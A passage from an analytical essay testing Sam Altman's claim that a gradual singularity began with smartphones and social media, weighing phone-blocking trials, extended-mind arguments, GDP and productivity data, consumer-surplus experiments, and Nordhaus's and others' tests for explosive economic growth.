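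Well-being rose from 4.65 to 5.05 on a seven-point scale in that group, and from 4.45 to 4.54 in the comparison group. Across both groups' blocks, well-being improved by 0.45 standard deviations, mental health by 0.56, and accuracy on a computer test of sustained attention by 0.23. These figures measure each person's change against the usual spread of such changes, so they are not strictly comparable with the Facebook figures. The improvement in attention was about as large as the decline from ten years of ageing.

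The participants knew what the study was about, and 83% already wanted to use their phones less, so some may have reported the improvement they expected. That matters less for the attention test than for the questionnaires. Only 313 people completed all three surveys, and they started with better mental health and attention than those who dropped out.

The trial also removed far more than social media. While their phones were offline, people slept slightly more and spent more time exercising, seeing others in person and being in nature. Much of the gain in mood seems to have come from these changes. A phone can make its owner less happy by taking up time they would have spent walking, without any algorithm choosing what they feel. Castelo and colleagues note that blocking Facebook alone also improves well-being, but only by a fifth as much, or about 0.09 on their scale.

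*Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* reports a German trial in which one group gave up smartphones for a week, another used them an hour less each day, and a third carried on as usual. Both changes improved life satisfaction, depression and anxiety, but four months later the benefits were stronger and more stable among those who had only cut down. This points against the idea that phones control people's moods, since one would then expect giving them up entirely to help more. The participants reported their own phone use, which people are bad at estimating.

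Given these numbers, "determine how we feel" is too strong. In the North American trial, 75% of the people who blocked the internet reported higher well-being after two weeks, but so did 47% of those who had changed nothing. Something else was clearly affecting people's moods. Feeds and phones influence how people feel, and phones as a whole seem to have more influence than any change to a feed.

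The evidence for Altman's claim that phones control what people do is somewhat stronger. All 467 participants agreed to the block, but only 266 set it up, and 119 kept to it well enough to meet the researchers' standard. Some may have lost interest, since they were paid either way. Still, most volunteers couldn't or wouldn't suspend the habit for two weeks, so it has a strong hold on them. These trials measured mood and attention, not opinions, so they don't test whether search engines decide what people think.

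### Calculators and crows

Hudson, a blogger who replied to Altman in 2017, restated the first premise more weakly, saying that feeds and search engines "influence" how people feel and think. He accepted that claim but denied that the merge had begun. He pointed out that television had faced similar complaints and that many of the problems people blame on social media had been growing long before it.

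His main objection is that relying on technology is not a sign of merging with it. He wrote that if using tools were enough, the merge would already have started in crows. Many adults trust a calculator to do sums they could not do by hand, and Hudson measures gaps with a laser because it is easier and more accurate than a tape.

Clark and Chalmers would not find the calculator example absurd. They discuss an engineer who always has a slide rule on his belt, and they would count such a tool as part of his thinking if it was reliably there when he needed it. Gertler, a philosopher who examined their argument, also takes it to imply that a calculator someone always carries and consistently uses may be part of that person's cognitive system. So a supporter of Altman can answer Hudson by accepting that people merged with their calculators too.

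That answer defends the idea of a merge but not Altman's date for it. Clark and Chalmers include language among the things that extend the mind, and Torres, who agrees with Altman that a merge is underway, says that humans have been merging with technology since *Homo habilis* made stone tools. If the merge is that old, it didn't begin with phones, and Altman needs a reason other than the extended mind to date its start to the 2010s.

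Torres tries to draw a line elsewhere, between technologies that improve human life, such as pacemakers, and technologies that would replace human beings with something else, such as uploading a mind to a computer. A phone that stores friends' numbers seems to belong with the pacemaker. As evidence that the merge has started, Torres instead cites chatbots, which students use to write their essays and lonely people use for company. When Torres asked a class of 350 students if they knew of a classmate who had generated a whole assignment with AI, about two-thirds raised their hands. That shows the practice was well known, but not how common it was, because many students may have been thinking of the same few people.

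Hudson proposed signs that are easier to check. He would look for technical progress with "humans out of the loop", such as new materials found by AI, software that improves itself to get more out of existing computers, and machines that design their own methods of manufacture. As a small example, he gave the new moves that AI programs had found in Go and chess. He also observed that computers had so far done little to speed up the search for mathematical proofs. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has weakened that observation, although a human, Alpöge, was still in the loop.

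### First stage or predecessor?

Phones and social media would be the first stage of a singularity only if superhuman AI depended on them and continued the process they started. Coming earlier is not enough. When a builder replaces an old barn with a house, the barn and the foundations both come before the walls, but only the foundations are a stage of the house, because the walls rest on them and continue the same work.

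AI depends partly on earlier internet technology. Much of the text used to train language models comes from websites and social networks, and companies that grew rich on search and advertising funded a great deal of AI research. But this dependence doesn't show that the singularity began with phones and social media, because AI also depends on electricity, and the first power station isn't usually considered the start of the singularity. The economic value of phones and free services doesn't show it either, since something can be very valuable without leading to anything else.

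Whether the same process continues depends on the second premise, that people and algorithms improve each other. A social network's algorithm learns from people's clicks what holds their attention, and gets better at holding it. In Good's intelligence explosion, the ability to design machines improves. An algorithm could keep getting better at holding people's attention without designing anything. Altman's example of AI that works out how to build better chips is much closer to what Good had in mind, but that loop depends on engineering, not on social media use. In 2017 Hudson said only that AI was "arguably" helping with chip layout.

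The human half of the loop fits the argument even less well. Altman complained that the internet had damaged his attention span, and the phone-blocking trial gives him some support. If he is right, users have become worse at concentrating as the algorithms have improved. That would be a serious harm, and also the opposite of Vinge's Intelligence Amplification, in which the combination of people and computers matters because it makes people more capable.

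A supporter could still say that phones prepared people to let software guide their choices, and that this will matter once the software is more intelligent than they are. That is plausible, and phones would be a first stage if people do hand their decisions over to superhuman AI, but not if AI progress stops well short of that. Like most claims that something is underway, the claim that the merge had started was therefore partly a forecast.

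### Could anything count against a gradual singularity?

Altman's fourth premise, that people miss slow changes, is true. But if the singularity is gradual, an ordinary day is just as likely during it as it would be without one, so ordinary days are not evidence for or against a singularity.

The difficulty comes when supporters also treat each advance as confirmation. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted of Altman's later statements that if the transformation can begin while daily life still seems normal, people can take each new AI ability as another sign that it has arrived. They can then count dramatic news as support for the claim without counting a lack of such news as evidence against it.

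A slow process can be measured even when it is hard to notice. Parents rarely see their child growing, but pencil marks on a door frame show the growth, and would also show if it had stopped. To make his claim testable, Altman would need to say what is rising, how fast it should rise, and what reading would show that he was wrong, but *The Merge* contains no such measure.

Clark and Chalmers wrote that if an outside device is part of someone's thinking, taking it away should lower that person's competence, much as removing part of the brain would. Torres expects something like this to happen to students who suddenly lose their chatbots. Researchers could test whether people are merging with their devices by taking a device away from people every few years and measuring how much worse they do. If people are merging with their devices, the drop in performance should grow over time.

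In the phone-blocking trial, people's attention improved when they lost the internet on their phones. This counts a little against the idea that the phone had become part of their minds, but the trial was not designed to test that idea. Participants still had their computers, and nobody tested them on finding their way around a strange city. A trial that tested the things people use phones for might well find a loss. That would be evidence of dependence, but supporters would still have to show that dependence leads to superhuman intelligence.

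### "The Gentle Singularity"

Altman returned to the subject in June 2025 in *The Gentle Singularity*, where he kept the idea of a gradual change that has already begun. "The singularity happens bit by bit," he wrote, "and the merge happens slowly." He also had a better explanation of why people don't notice, which is that "wonders become routine" and then people expect them. They are amazed when AI writes a beautiful paragraph, and soon they ask when it will write a beautiful novel.

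As evidence for the beginning, he now cited GPT-4, o3 and ChatGPT instead of phones and search engines. He said ChatGPT was in some sense already more powerful than any human who had ever lived. He also argued that AI was helping people build better AI, which is a much more direct link to Good's intelligence explosion than anything in the 2017 essay.

Altman did bring up social media feeds again in 2025, but as a warning. He called them an example of "misaligned AI", meaning AI that does not pursue what people really want. He wrote that they are very good at keeping people scrolling because they exploit something in the brain that overrides long-term preferences. This fits his old complaint about addiction, and it doesn't strictly contradict the claim that feeds were an early stage, since early stages can go badly. But he was now describing feeds as working against their users, after citing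 them in 2017 as evidence that humans and machines were becoming one team.

He also changed how he described the growth. In 2017 he observed that computer hardware and the number of smart people working on AI were both growing exponentially, and he warned that "double exponential functions get away from you fast". But multiplying two exponentials only gives a faster exponential. If hardware and the number of researchers each double every two years, their product doubles every year, whereas the doubling time of a true double exponential keeps shrinking. In 2025 he described progress as "one smooth curve" of exponential growth, which fits his two trends better. But an exponential curve has no special point at which a takeoff could start.

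The new essay, unlike *The Merge*, contained predictions with dates. Altman wrote that agents that can do "real cognitive work" had already arrived in 2025. Almost a year later, Hassabis said more cautiously that agents were starting to work. Altman also predicted that systems able to "figure out novel insights" would likely arrive in 2026. He was right in the ordinary sense of the phrase, since Claude's choice of the length of the chain in the Riemann proof is hard to describe as anything but a novel insight. But the example is doubtful if the AI has to supply the central idea, because that idea came from Alpöge.

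The prediction that 2027 "may see the arrival of robots that can do tasks in the real world" is just as loosely worded. Robots have welded cars for decades, so it could be read as having come true before Altman wrote it. It would be a remarkable achievement if the robots had to meet a stricter standard, such as LeCun's demand for a robot that can do what an eight-year-old can do without prior training. But Altman said only that such robots may arrive, so he will not have been wrong if 2027 ends without them.

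## How large a change smartphones and free online services made

Billions of people started using smartphones and free online services within about fifteen years. If that changed life as much as Altman claimed, one might expect the change to show up in the two statistics economists usually check first, gross domestic product (GDP) and productivity growth. GDP is the market value of the final goods and services a country produces. Productivity growth is the rise in output for given inputs, such as an hour of work.

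### Looking for computers and phones

Computers raised the same problem a generation earlier. In *We'd Better Watch Out* (1987), the economist Robert Solow reviewed a book that described a revolution in automated manufacturing. "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics," he wrote. He said productivity growth had slowed everywhere during this supposed revolution, even in Japan.

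Economists have offered many explanations for the productivity paradox. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) assesses the explanation that computers were not really everywhere, since they made up a small share of the economy and of its equipment. Another explanation is that computers needed time to affect productivity. The historian Paul David compared the computer to the electric dynamo, which dates from 1866 but took decades to affect the productivity of whole economies (Econlib, 2007).

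The later figures support the idea of a delay. Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, gives these averages for American businesses outside farming:

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year | What was spreading |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 2.7% | Television, jet travel |
| 1974–1994 | 1.5% | Personal computers |
| 1995–2004 | 2.8% | The web, basic mobile phones |
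| 2005–2015 | 1.3% | Smartphones, social media |

In *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) think that information technology plausibly caused the decade of fast productivity growth, as manufacturers and retailers reorganised to cut stock, waste and staff. Solow was right in 1987 that computers had not shown up in the productivity statistics, but they did raise productivity within about ten years. Growth then fell again, just as smartphones arrived.

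Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who was at OpenAI when it started and later led Tesla's self-driving work, made an argument like Solow's in October 2025. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had looked for AI in GDP, and then for technologies he considered transformative, such as computers and mobile phones. "You can't find them in GDP," he said. "GDP is the same exponential." He thinks such technologies spread so slowly that their effects average out into that exponential. The first iPhone, for example, had no App Store, though people remember its launch as a major change.

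The table gives some reason to doubt him about computers, although it measures productivity rather than GDP. He did not conclude that these technologies were unimportant. He thinks that people have been automating work for hundreds of years, that "we're in an intelligence explosion already", and that AI will keep growth on its usual path of about 2% a year. Patel objected that growth was far slower before the Industrial Revolution, so the path has changed before.

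A steady growth curve also can't show how fast the economy would have grown without phones. If the gains from older inventions were running out, newer inventions could be what kept growth at 2%.

This fact could mean either that smartphones and free services changed less than people feel they did, or that they changed a great deal in ways GDP does not record.

### Why GDP misses free services

GDP counts goods at their market price, so it counts a free service at zero, however much its users value it. Consumer surplus is the value people get from a good beyond what they pay for it, which for a free service is all of its value.

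GDP can even fall when people become better off. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023) gives an example along these lines. Someone buys a camera for $200 and a phone for $300. When both wear out, the same person pays $300 for a smartphone that takes equally good pictures. Their spending and their contribution to GDP have both fallen by $200, but they have everything they had before and $200 to spare.

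Worldwide shipments of digital cameras fell from 121 million in 2010 to 24 million in 2016, while the number of photographs people took each year rose from 350 billion in 2010 to an estimated 2.5 trillion in 2017. Statisticians can correct for this shift to phones by recording a fall in price when a phone improves but sells for the same amount, but the US Bureau of Labor Statistics only started doing so for phone hardware in 2018.

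GDP includes the advertising that pays for many free services, although Wikipedia carries none. But advertisers pay for views, regardless of how useful viewers find the page.

### What people want for giving up Facebook

Free services have no price, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated one by experiment. In 2016 and 2017 they asked each of 2,885 American Facebook users to choose between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month in return for a randomly chosen amount, from $1 to $1,000. They said in advance that they would carry out the choice of one participant in every 200 and check online that those who had sold their access stayed away. This gave people a reason to answer truthfully, because someone who refused $50 but would have been happy to take it risked missing out on the money.

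The share of people who kept Facebook fell as the payments offered for giving it up rose. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used this decline to estimate that the median user wanted $42.17 to give it up for a month, with a margin of error from about $33 to $54. More than a fifth of users valued the month of access at over $1,000.

They then used these answers to calculate "GDP-B", a measure that adds the benefits of new and free goods to GDP. Facebook was worth $42.17 a month, or $506 a year, to the median user, and about $102 billion a year to its 202 million American users. Facebook did not exist in 2003, so adding that sum only to 2017 GDP raises total growth between the two years from 28.8% to 29.5%, an increase of about 0.05 percentage points a year.

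A second method adds about 0.11 percentage points to annual growth. It treats Facebook as if it had been on sale in 2003 at a price too high for anyone to buy it, and counts the fall from that price as a gain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the price at $2,152 a year, but it can't be observed, and the result depends heavily on it. Estimated average growth would rise from 1.83% to 1.84% a year using the lowest price they considered, and to 2.20% using the highest.

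Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked 213 students in the Netherlands for the smallest sum they would accept to go without their phone cameras for a month. The researchers drew a price at random and randomly chose a small group of the students. Anyone in that group who had asked for less than the price received it and had their camera covered with a signed seal that would break if peeled off. The median sum was €68.13, with a margin of error from about €34 to €137. That is over €800 a year for a part that cost perhaps $20 to $35 to make. Counting this value would add about 0.21 percentage points a year to Dutch growth, and the researchers estimate that all improvements in smartphones would add about 0.6 points.

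Adding up the values of single apps may give too low a total. According to the University of Cambridge's *How Should We Measure the Digital Economy?*, people asked for more to give up a whole category of digital goods than the sum of what they asked for to give up each app in it separately. This makes sense, because someone who loses one messaging app can switch to another.

The values could also be too high. Each participant who sold their access would have lost Facebook while their friends stayed on it, which may be worse than losing it along with everyone else. People may also demand money to give up a habit that does them little good. In the phone-blocking trial by Castelo and colleagues, well-being rose even though most volunteers did not keep to the block. A choice experiment would count their reluctance to go without as a benefit of the phone.

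### Can the missing benefits explain the slowdown?

If free services are worth this much, the productivity slowdown after 2004 might be an illusion. Productivity would have kept growing at the old rate, but consumers would have received more and more of the gains free of charge. To test this idea, Syverson first calculated how much output would have to be missing. If productivity had kept growing at its 1995–2004 rate, American GDP in 2015 would have been about 15% higher, a difference of $2.7 trillion, or $8,400 per person.

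He then looked for the missing money in four ways, first by comparing countries. Productivity growth slowed in all 30 countries he examined except Spain, and the slowdown was no larger in countries where more households had broadband or the technology industry was bigger. But his broadband figures come from 2007, the year of the first iPhone, so they may be a poor guide to later smartphone use.

Next, he gathered other economists' estimates of what the internet is worth to consumers beyond what they pay for it. Most came to less than 5% of the missing output. By far the largest, $842 billion, comes from valuing all leisure time at the average after-tax wage, and even that is less than a third of the missing output.

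Third, to fill the gap, the industries that make digital products would have had to create unrecorded benefits worth five times the recorded growth in their output. Finally, if firms were paying workers to make things they then gave away, national income should have exceeded the recorded value of national output. It did, but the difference appeared in 1998, during the fast decade, and came from unusually high profits instead of wages. Syverson did not think any one of these tests was decisive, but together they make it hard to blame measurement for most of the slowdown.

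Byrne and colleagues tried to correct the statistics by using better prices for computers and software and allowing for online shopping and faster internet connections. These corrections raised estimated growth after 2004, but they raised it by more for 1995 to 2004, partly because the United States made more of its own computer hardware then. The estimated slowdown therefore became slightly larger.

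Their comparison matters because the statistics have always missed some of the value of new goods. Video recorders and mobile phones entered the American consumer price index about a decade after they appeared, when their prices had fallen by about 80%. Such omissions make growth look too low in every period, but they can make growth appear to slow only if they get larger. Smartphones may have added 0.6 points each year, a sizeable part of the 1.5-point fall in American productivity growth, but they help to explain the fall only if earlier inventions brought much smaller unrecorded gains.

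Byrne and colleagues also argue that most of the value of Facebook does not belong in market output because, like the value of watching television or playing football with one's children, it comes largely from people's own use of their free time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree that GDP measures production, and say this is why another measure is needed. Both sides can be right, since people may have gained a great deal from free services while growth in what they could produce in an hour of paid work slowed.

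### Running water or everything since 2002

In 2012 the economist Robert Gordon gauged the size of the change without using GDP, by asking audiences to choose between two options. The first was to keep running water, indoor toilets and the technology of 2002, including laptops and the web, but nothing invented since. The second was to keep every invention up to 2012, including Facebook and the iPad, but carry water into the house and use an outdoor toilet. He reported that people considered the first option the obvious choice.

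Gordon's question, like the Facebook experiment, was about what people would give up. His audiences did not actually have to give anything up, but few people would doubt their answers. The result counts against the idea that the inventions of those ten years changed life as much as the greatest inventions of the past.

But the choice is also lopsided, because Gordon set the whole value of running water, which took many decades to reach most homes, against ten years of inventions. People would give up all of medicine before they gave up food, but that doesn't mean medicine made little difference. To find out if change had slowed, one would have to compare the inventions of 2002 to 2012 with those of another ten-year period, such as 1902 to 1912.

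### Investment that nobody records

A third possibility is that the gains are real but delayed. *Why Is Productivity Growth Slow?* (Syverson, 2018) lists this delay as one of four explanations, alongside false hopes, poor measurement and gains that only a few people enjoy. Syverson, Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock described how such a delay would distort the statistics, a pattern they named the productivity J-curve.

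Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year. It moves ten of them to redesigning the business around a new technology, so output falls to 90. The new design is a valuable investment, but it has no market price and does not appear in the figures. Measured productivity therefore falls by 10%. A few years later the redesign is complete, and the same 100 workers make 120 units. Measured productivity has risen by a third from its low point, although the real improvement over the old way of working is only 20%. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs steeply, like the letter J.

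In the Facebook experiments, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors on GDP-B measured benefits to consumers, whereas the J-curve concerns unmeasured investment by firms. Syverson can therefore support the J-curve and still deny that free services account for the slowdown.

The J-curve fits the history of computers well, but it fits phones less obviously. Much of what people do on their phones is leisure, which doesn't require firms to redesign anything. Byrne and colleagues also found that counting more of firms' investment in things like organisation and training did little to reduce the slowdown after 2004.

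It is also easy to misuse, because a firm that wastes ten workers' time on a useless technology has the same drop in measured productivity as one preparing for a breakthrough. Telling them apart at the time would require examining what the workers are building.

### Flat statistics and a possible singularity

Flat productivity figures do little to show whether phones were an early stage of a singularity or a pleasant addition to life that led to no larger change. The figures would stay flat in the second case, and they might stay flat for years in the first, as they did while computers spread before 1995. Flat figures are evidence against the stronger claim that output growth has already sped up sharply, unless the statistics miss far more than Syverson, or Byrne and colleagues, found.

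Benefits that GDP misses don't by themselves show that growth has accelerated, because GDP may have missed other benefits in earlier periods. Suppose recorded growth is 2% a year and free services add 0.6 points that GDP misses, making full growth 2.6%. If full growth was also 2.6% in the age of television, it has not accelerated, however much people value their phones.

To show acceleration, researchers would need evidence that the unrecorded part is growing faster than it used to. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that no one has estimates comparable to the Facebook figures for what radio or television was worth to people when it was new. Researchers could start a record now by repeating the experiments every few years for whole categories of free services. If the yearly addition to growth kept rising, that would suggest that the benefits to consumers were accelerating.

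## Economic growth as a test

An economy that doubled every few years would be hard to miss in the statistics, even though they can leave out the value of a free map on a phone. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the Yale economist William Nordhaus defined the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year. He then worked out which changes should appear in the economy beforehand and looked for them in American data. He hoped the tests would serve as a "running scoreboard" that others could update.

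### Why cheap computing need not speed up growth

The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2012, yet economic growth hardly changed. Nordhaus argues that this is because the economy needs other inputs besides information. For example, a bakery with free computing would still need flour, an oven and someone to load it.

The result depends on how easily firms can replace those other inputs with information. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Suppose computing becomes 10% cheaper compared with labour. If the elasticity is 1.25, firms use about 12.5% more computing per worker, so their spending on computing rises by about 2.5% relative to wages. If the elasticity is 0.75, they use only about 7.5% more per worker, and computing's share of their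 spending falls even though they have more of it. If the elasticity is exactly 1, the shares stay the same.

These shares determine how much the progress in computing adds to growth. In Nordhaus's model there are two inputs, labour and "information capital", and output grows as follows:

growth of output = capital's share × (improvement in capital + growth in the amount of capital) + labour's share × growth of labour

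If capital gets 10% better each year, its amount grows by 3% and the number of workers stays constant, then output grows by 1.3% a year with a capital share of 10% and by 10.4% with a share of 80%. When the elasticity is above 1, capital's share rises as capital improves, so growth moves from the lower rate towards the higher one.

Faster growth of output also makes the amount of capital grow faster, because people invest a fixed fraction of output in new capital. Once capital's share is close to 100%, output is proportional to the amount of capital times its quality. Each unit of capital then produces 10% more every year and so funds 10% more new capital. As a result, the growth rate keeps rising, with no upper limit.

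If the elasticity is below 1, capital's share and growth in output per person both fall towards zero, and further progress in computing eventually makes no difference to the economy. If the elasticity is exactly 1, growth settles at a constant rate.

The first result surprised Nordhaus, so he checked it with a simulation. He assumed constant labour, a 10% yearly improvement in capital and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth looks unremarkable for decades, passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%, and exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. In year 80, wages grow by 200% a year. Workers' share of income shrinks towards zero, but total income grows so fast that they still become rich.

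The simulated economy meets the economists' definition of a singularity but not the mathematicians'. Its growth rate rises without limit but stays finite at every date, so output never becomes infinite.

### The tests and their results

Nordhaus checked whether the American economy was moving in the direction the model requires. The table combines the tests from the 2015 paper and a later revision. For some of the tests, the last column gives the corresponding figures from the productivity statistics that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published in November 2026.

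| Test | What a coming singularity requires | What Nordhaus found | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (added 2017) | Above 1 | Ambiguous. Close to 1 | Not covered |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Negative. Slightly lower after 1990 than before | Output per hour up 2.1% in a year |
| Capital's share of income | Rising towards 100% | Positive but slow. Up almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | 47.0%, the highest since the series began in 1947 |
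| Price of capital goods relative to wages (2015 only) | Falling faster and faster | Negative. Fell 1.5% a year in the 1990s and 0.5% a year in 2000–2012 | Not covered |
| Amount of capital relative to output | Rising faster and faster | Negative. Fell 0.2% a year in 2000–2012 | Not covered |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising towards 100% | Positive but slow. From 4.6% in 1960 to 10.1% in 2012 | Not covered |
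| Real wages (2015 only) | Rising faster and faster | Negative. Growth in private business slowed from 2.6% a year in the 1990s to 1.5% | Real hourly pay up 1.0% in a year |
| Productivity outside the technology industries (added 2017) | Speeding up, if poor statistics are hiding the gains | Negative. No general acceleration | Not covered |
| Consumer spending | Moving towards goods whose prices fall fastest | Negative. Moved slightly away from them | Not covered |

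The whole argument depends on the elasticity, which is also the figure economists know least about. Published estimates run from about 0.7 to 1.25. Nordhaus's estimate for American business since 1948 was 1.08 if he assumed that technical progress had favoured capital and labour equally, and 0.66 if he allowed for a steady bias towards one of them. He concluded that on this question "the data speak softly if at all". For information capital alone, he found an elasticity above 1 over most of the period since 1929, but for computers it dropped to 0.6 after 2000.

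The two positive results are trends towards a singularity, but both are still far from reaching it. If capital's share of income kept rising by 0.47 points a year, it would reach 80% in about 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital's share of all capital grew by about 1.5% a year between 1960 and 2012, and at that pace it would reach 80% in the middle of the next century. Nordhaus concluded that "the Singularity is not near", but in 2015 he called this conclusion tentative and invited people worried about a singularity to keep applying the tests.

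The last test in the table concerns demand instead of production. If people spent a growing share of their money on goods that computing makes cheap, the average growth rate would move towards that of the computing industry. Nordhaus examined 89 types of consumer spending since 1929 and found a slight shift the other way, which lowered growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Even a favourable shift adds little at first. In his example, computers' share of consumer spending rises from 2.0% to 2.6% in ten years, which raises total consumption growth from 1.20% to 1.26% a year.

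### How the paper changed

In 2015 Nordhaus thought that either demand or production could cause a singularity. In a January 2017 revision, he kept only production as a possible cause (Nordhaus 2017). A shift in demand can at most raise the whole economy's growth rate to that of its fastest-growing industry, whereas growth in his production model has no such limit.

He also changed the list of tests. In 2015, five of the seven tests were negative. In 2017, he dropped wages and the price of capital goods, and added the elasticity and a check for poor measurement. Four of the six tests on production were then negative or ambiguous.

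Unmeasured improvements in technology should raise the measured productivity of the firms that buy it. If statisticians underestimate how much an airline's software has improved, the airline will fill more seats with what look like the same inputs, so its measured productivity will jump. Nordhaus therefore looked for a jump across the industries that use computers. From 1987 to 2014, productivity rose by 7.6% a year in computer and electronics manufacturing but by only 2.7% in air transport, the next highest, and there was no general acceleration. This rules out large hidden gains in business, but not in the goods and services households get for free.

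Average pay is a poor test for a singularity because it might rise or fall on the way to one. Nordhaus pointed out that if machines can fully replace unskilled workers but not skilled ones, unskilled wages will fall along with the price of the machines, while skilled wages rise sharply.

Nordhaus (2021) published the paper in an economics journal. The accompanying *Data and Code* includes a file on productivity by industry, which suggests that the published version kept the new check. The data files date from 2014 to 2019, so even the published tests use data from before ChatGPT's release.

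### Do newer figures change the verdict?

The result of the productivity test has changed the most. According to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. This change is in the direction a singularity requires, but American productivity grew faster in the quarter-century after the Second World War and during the internet boom, and no singularity followed. At 2.2% a year, output per hour takes about 32 years to double.

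The 3.6% in the headline is the growth over a year if the third quarter's pace continued. Quarterly figures are unreliable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) first put growth in the second quarter at 1.4% and later raised it to 2.1%. The bureau's summary, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, uses the change over a full year, which is steadier.

Capital's share of income has risen further than Nordhaus projected. He counted all income that does not go to workers as capital's, and in his chart that share never passed 42% between 1948 and 2015. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put labour's share at 53.8% in the last quarter of 2025, then a record low, and by the third quarter of 2026 it had fallen to 53.0%, leaving 47.0% for capital. This figure may not be exactly comparable with Nordhaus's because the data have since been revised.

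Capital's share would have to rise another 33 points to reach 80%. That would take 70 years at Nordhaus's rate of 0.47 points a year. At the rate of the last three quarters, a little over a point a year, it would take about 31 years, until the late 2050s. Three quarters are far too few for a forecast, but the difference shows how much his date depends on the choice of trend.

The fall in labour's share may also have little to do with computers. Stronger market power or weaker unions would also cause a fall, and Nordhaus said that nobody understood the earlier one well enough to attribute it to information technology. A fall concentrated in the industries that use the most AI would be a better sign.

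Spending on AI data centres should have raised information capital's share of the total capital stock. But the effect will be gradual, because the test counts all private buildings and equipment, including houses, and not just what firms bought this year. A rush to buy scarce AI chips could even raise the price of capital goods, which would be evidence against a singularity on the 2015 list.

The newer data turn one negative result weakly positive and strengthen another that was already positive. They don't change the conclusion that there was no sign of growth approaching 20% a year in 2026.

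Forecasters who expected faster growth have had to explain why it hasn't happened. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* compares Kurzweil's forecasts with American GDP growth, which in its figures exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, at the start of a housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil acknowledged a "productivity puzzle" in his 2024 book. If technology were destroying more jobs than it created, the same output would need fewer hours of work, and productivity should be rising markedly.

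### What the model leaves out

The economist Robin Hanson, who has written about the economics of a singularity since the 1990s, largely accepted the negative result. His *Failed Singularity Model* adds that the model also fails because the best estimates put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital below 1. But he pointed out that many other models of a singularity are possible, and asked whether anyone could produce a simple one that fits the data better.

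Nordhaus noted that growth in the model accelerates although the rate of innovation never changes. Capital improves by 10% a year throughout, and all the acceleration comes from using more of it. In Good's intelligence explosion, by contrast, the improvement itself speeds up, because the machines do the designing. Nordhaus mentioned models in which new knowledge helps to produce more knowledge, but he set them aside, partly because productivity growth had not accelerated. His tests can therefore show that the economy isn't approaching the kind of singularity in the model, but they provide much less evidence about the kind that the heads of AI companies have in mind.

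A commenter on an online forum also complained in *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* that Nordhaus relied on a fairly small amount of short-term data and a very opinionated model of technical change. The commenter still took the results as evidence against a singularity soon, but gave one a meaningful probability. These views are compatible, since results from a narrow model can lower the estimated odds of a singularity without ruling it out.

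Many economists would also object that these are lagging signs. Productivity speeds up only once machines are doing much of the work, so the productivity test could confirm a singularity but would give little warning of one. The two share tests would give more warning, because in the model the shares have to rise before growth can. But a straight-line projection of a share assumes that the trend will not accelerate, and the test is supposed to detect that acceleration.

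### Two sharper thresholds

Nordhaus's 20% is a convenient round number. In a 2021 report for Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, Tom Davidson used 30% a year as his threshold for "explosive growth" and found such growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain. Two other proposals use a comparison of doubling times instead of a round number.

Hanson's 2008 article *Economics of the Singularity* divides economic history into modes of growth, each with a roughly steady doubling time. The human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. The move to farming made growth about 280 times faster, and the move to industry made it about 60 times faster again. If a third transition sped up growth by a factor in that range, the world economy would double every three weeks to three months.

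Two past transitions are a very small sample, and nothing guarantees a third. Hanson's scheme is still a useful test because it is so demanding. The internet boom almost doubled American productivity growth, whereas a new growth mode would multiply the economy's growth rate by at least several dozen.

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would involve faster growth than any in economic history.

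If output grows by 10%, 15%, 22% and 33% in four successive years, it slightly more than doubles, though it doesn't come close to doubling in any single year. People would have several years of extraordinary growth as a warning. They would have no such warning if output grew by 3% a year until the year in which it doubled. Christiano's comparison is about how suddenly the change comes, but the four-year doubling also works as a test of whether it has begun.

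| Time for output to double | Growth per year | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000 years | 0.0003% | Hanson's foraging mode |
| 900 years | 0.08% | Hanson's farming mode |
| 23 years | 3% | Roughly the world economy in recent years |
| 15 years | 4.7% | Hanson's industrial mode |
| 4 years | 19% | Christiano's longer interval |
| 3.8 years | 20% | Nordhaus's threshold |
| 2.6 years | 30% | Davidson's threshold |
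| 1 year | 100% | Christiano's shorter interval |
| 3 months | 1,500% | A new mode, 60 times faster than industry |
| 3 weeks | Output multiplies more than 100,000 times | A new mode, about 280 times faster |

Nordhaus's threshold and Christiano's four-year doubling are almost the same. At 3% a year, the world economy grows by less than 13% in four years, so its annual growth rate would have to be about six times as high to meet either one.

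The bottom rows also show a practical limit of the test. Statistical offices usually publish their first estimate of a quarter's output about a month after the quarter ends. If the economy doubled every three months, it would have grown by about another 26 percent by the time the estimate was published.

### Why output could lag behind ability

An AI system could be superhuman at many things for years without changing any of these numbers. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones examined one reason in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). Production consists of many tasks, and if they are hard to substitute for one another, the tasks that improve slowly, which economists call weak links, limit total output.

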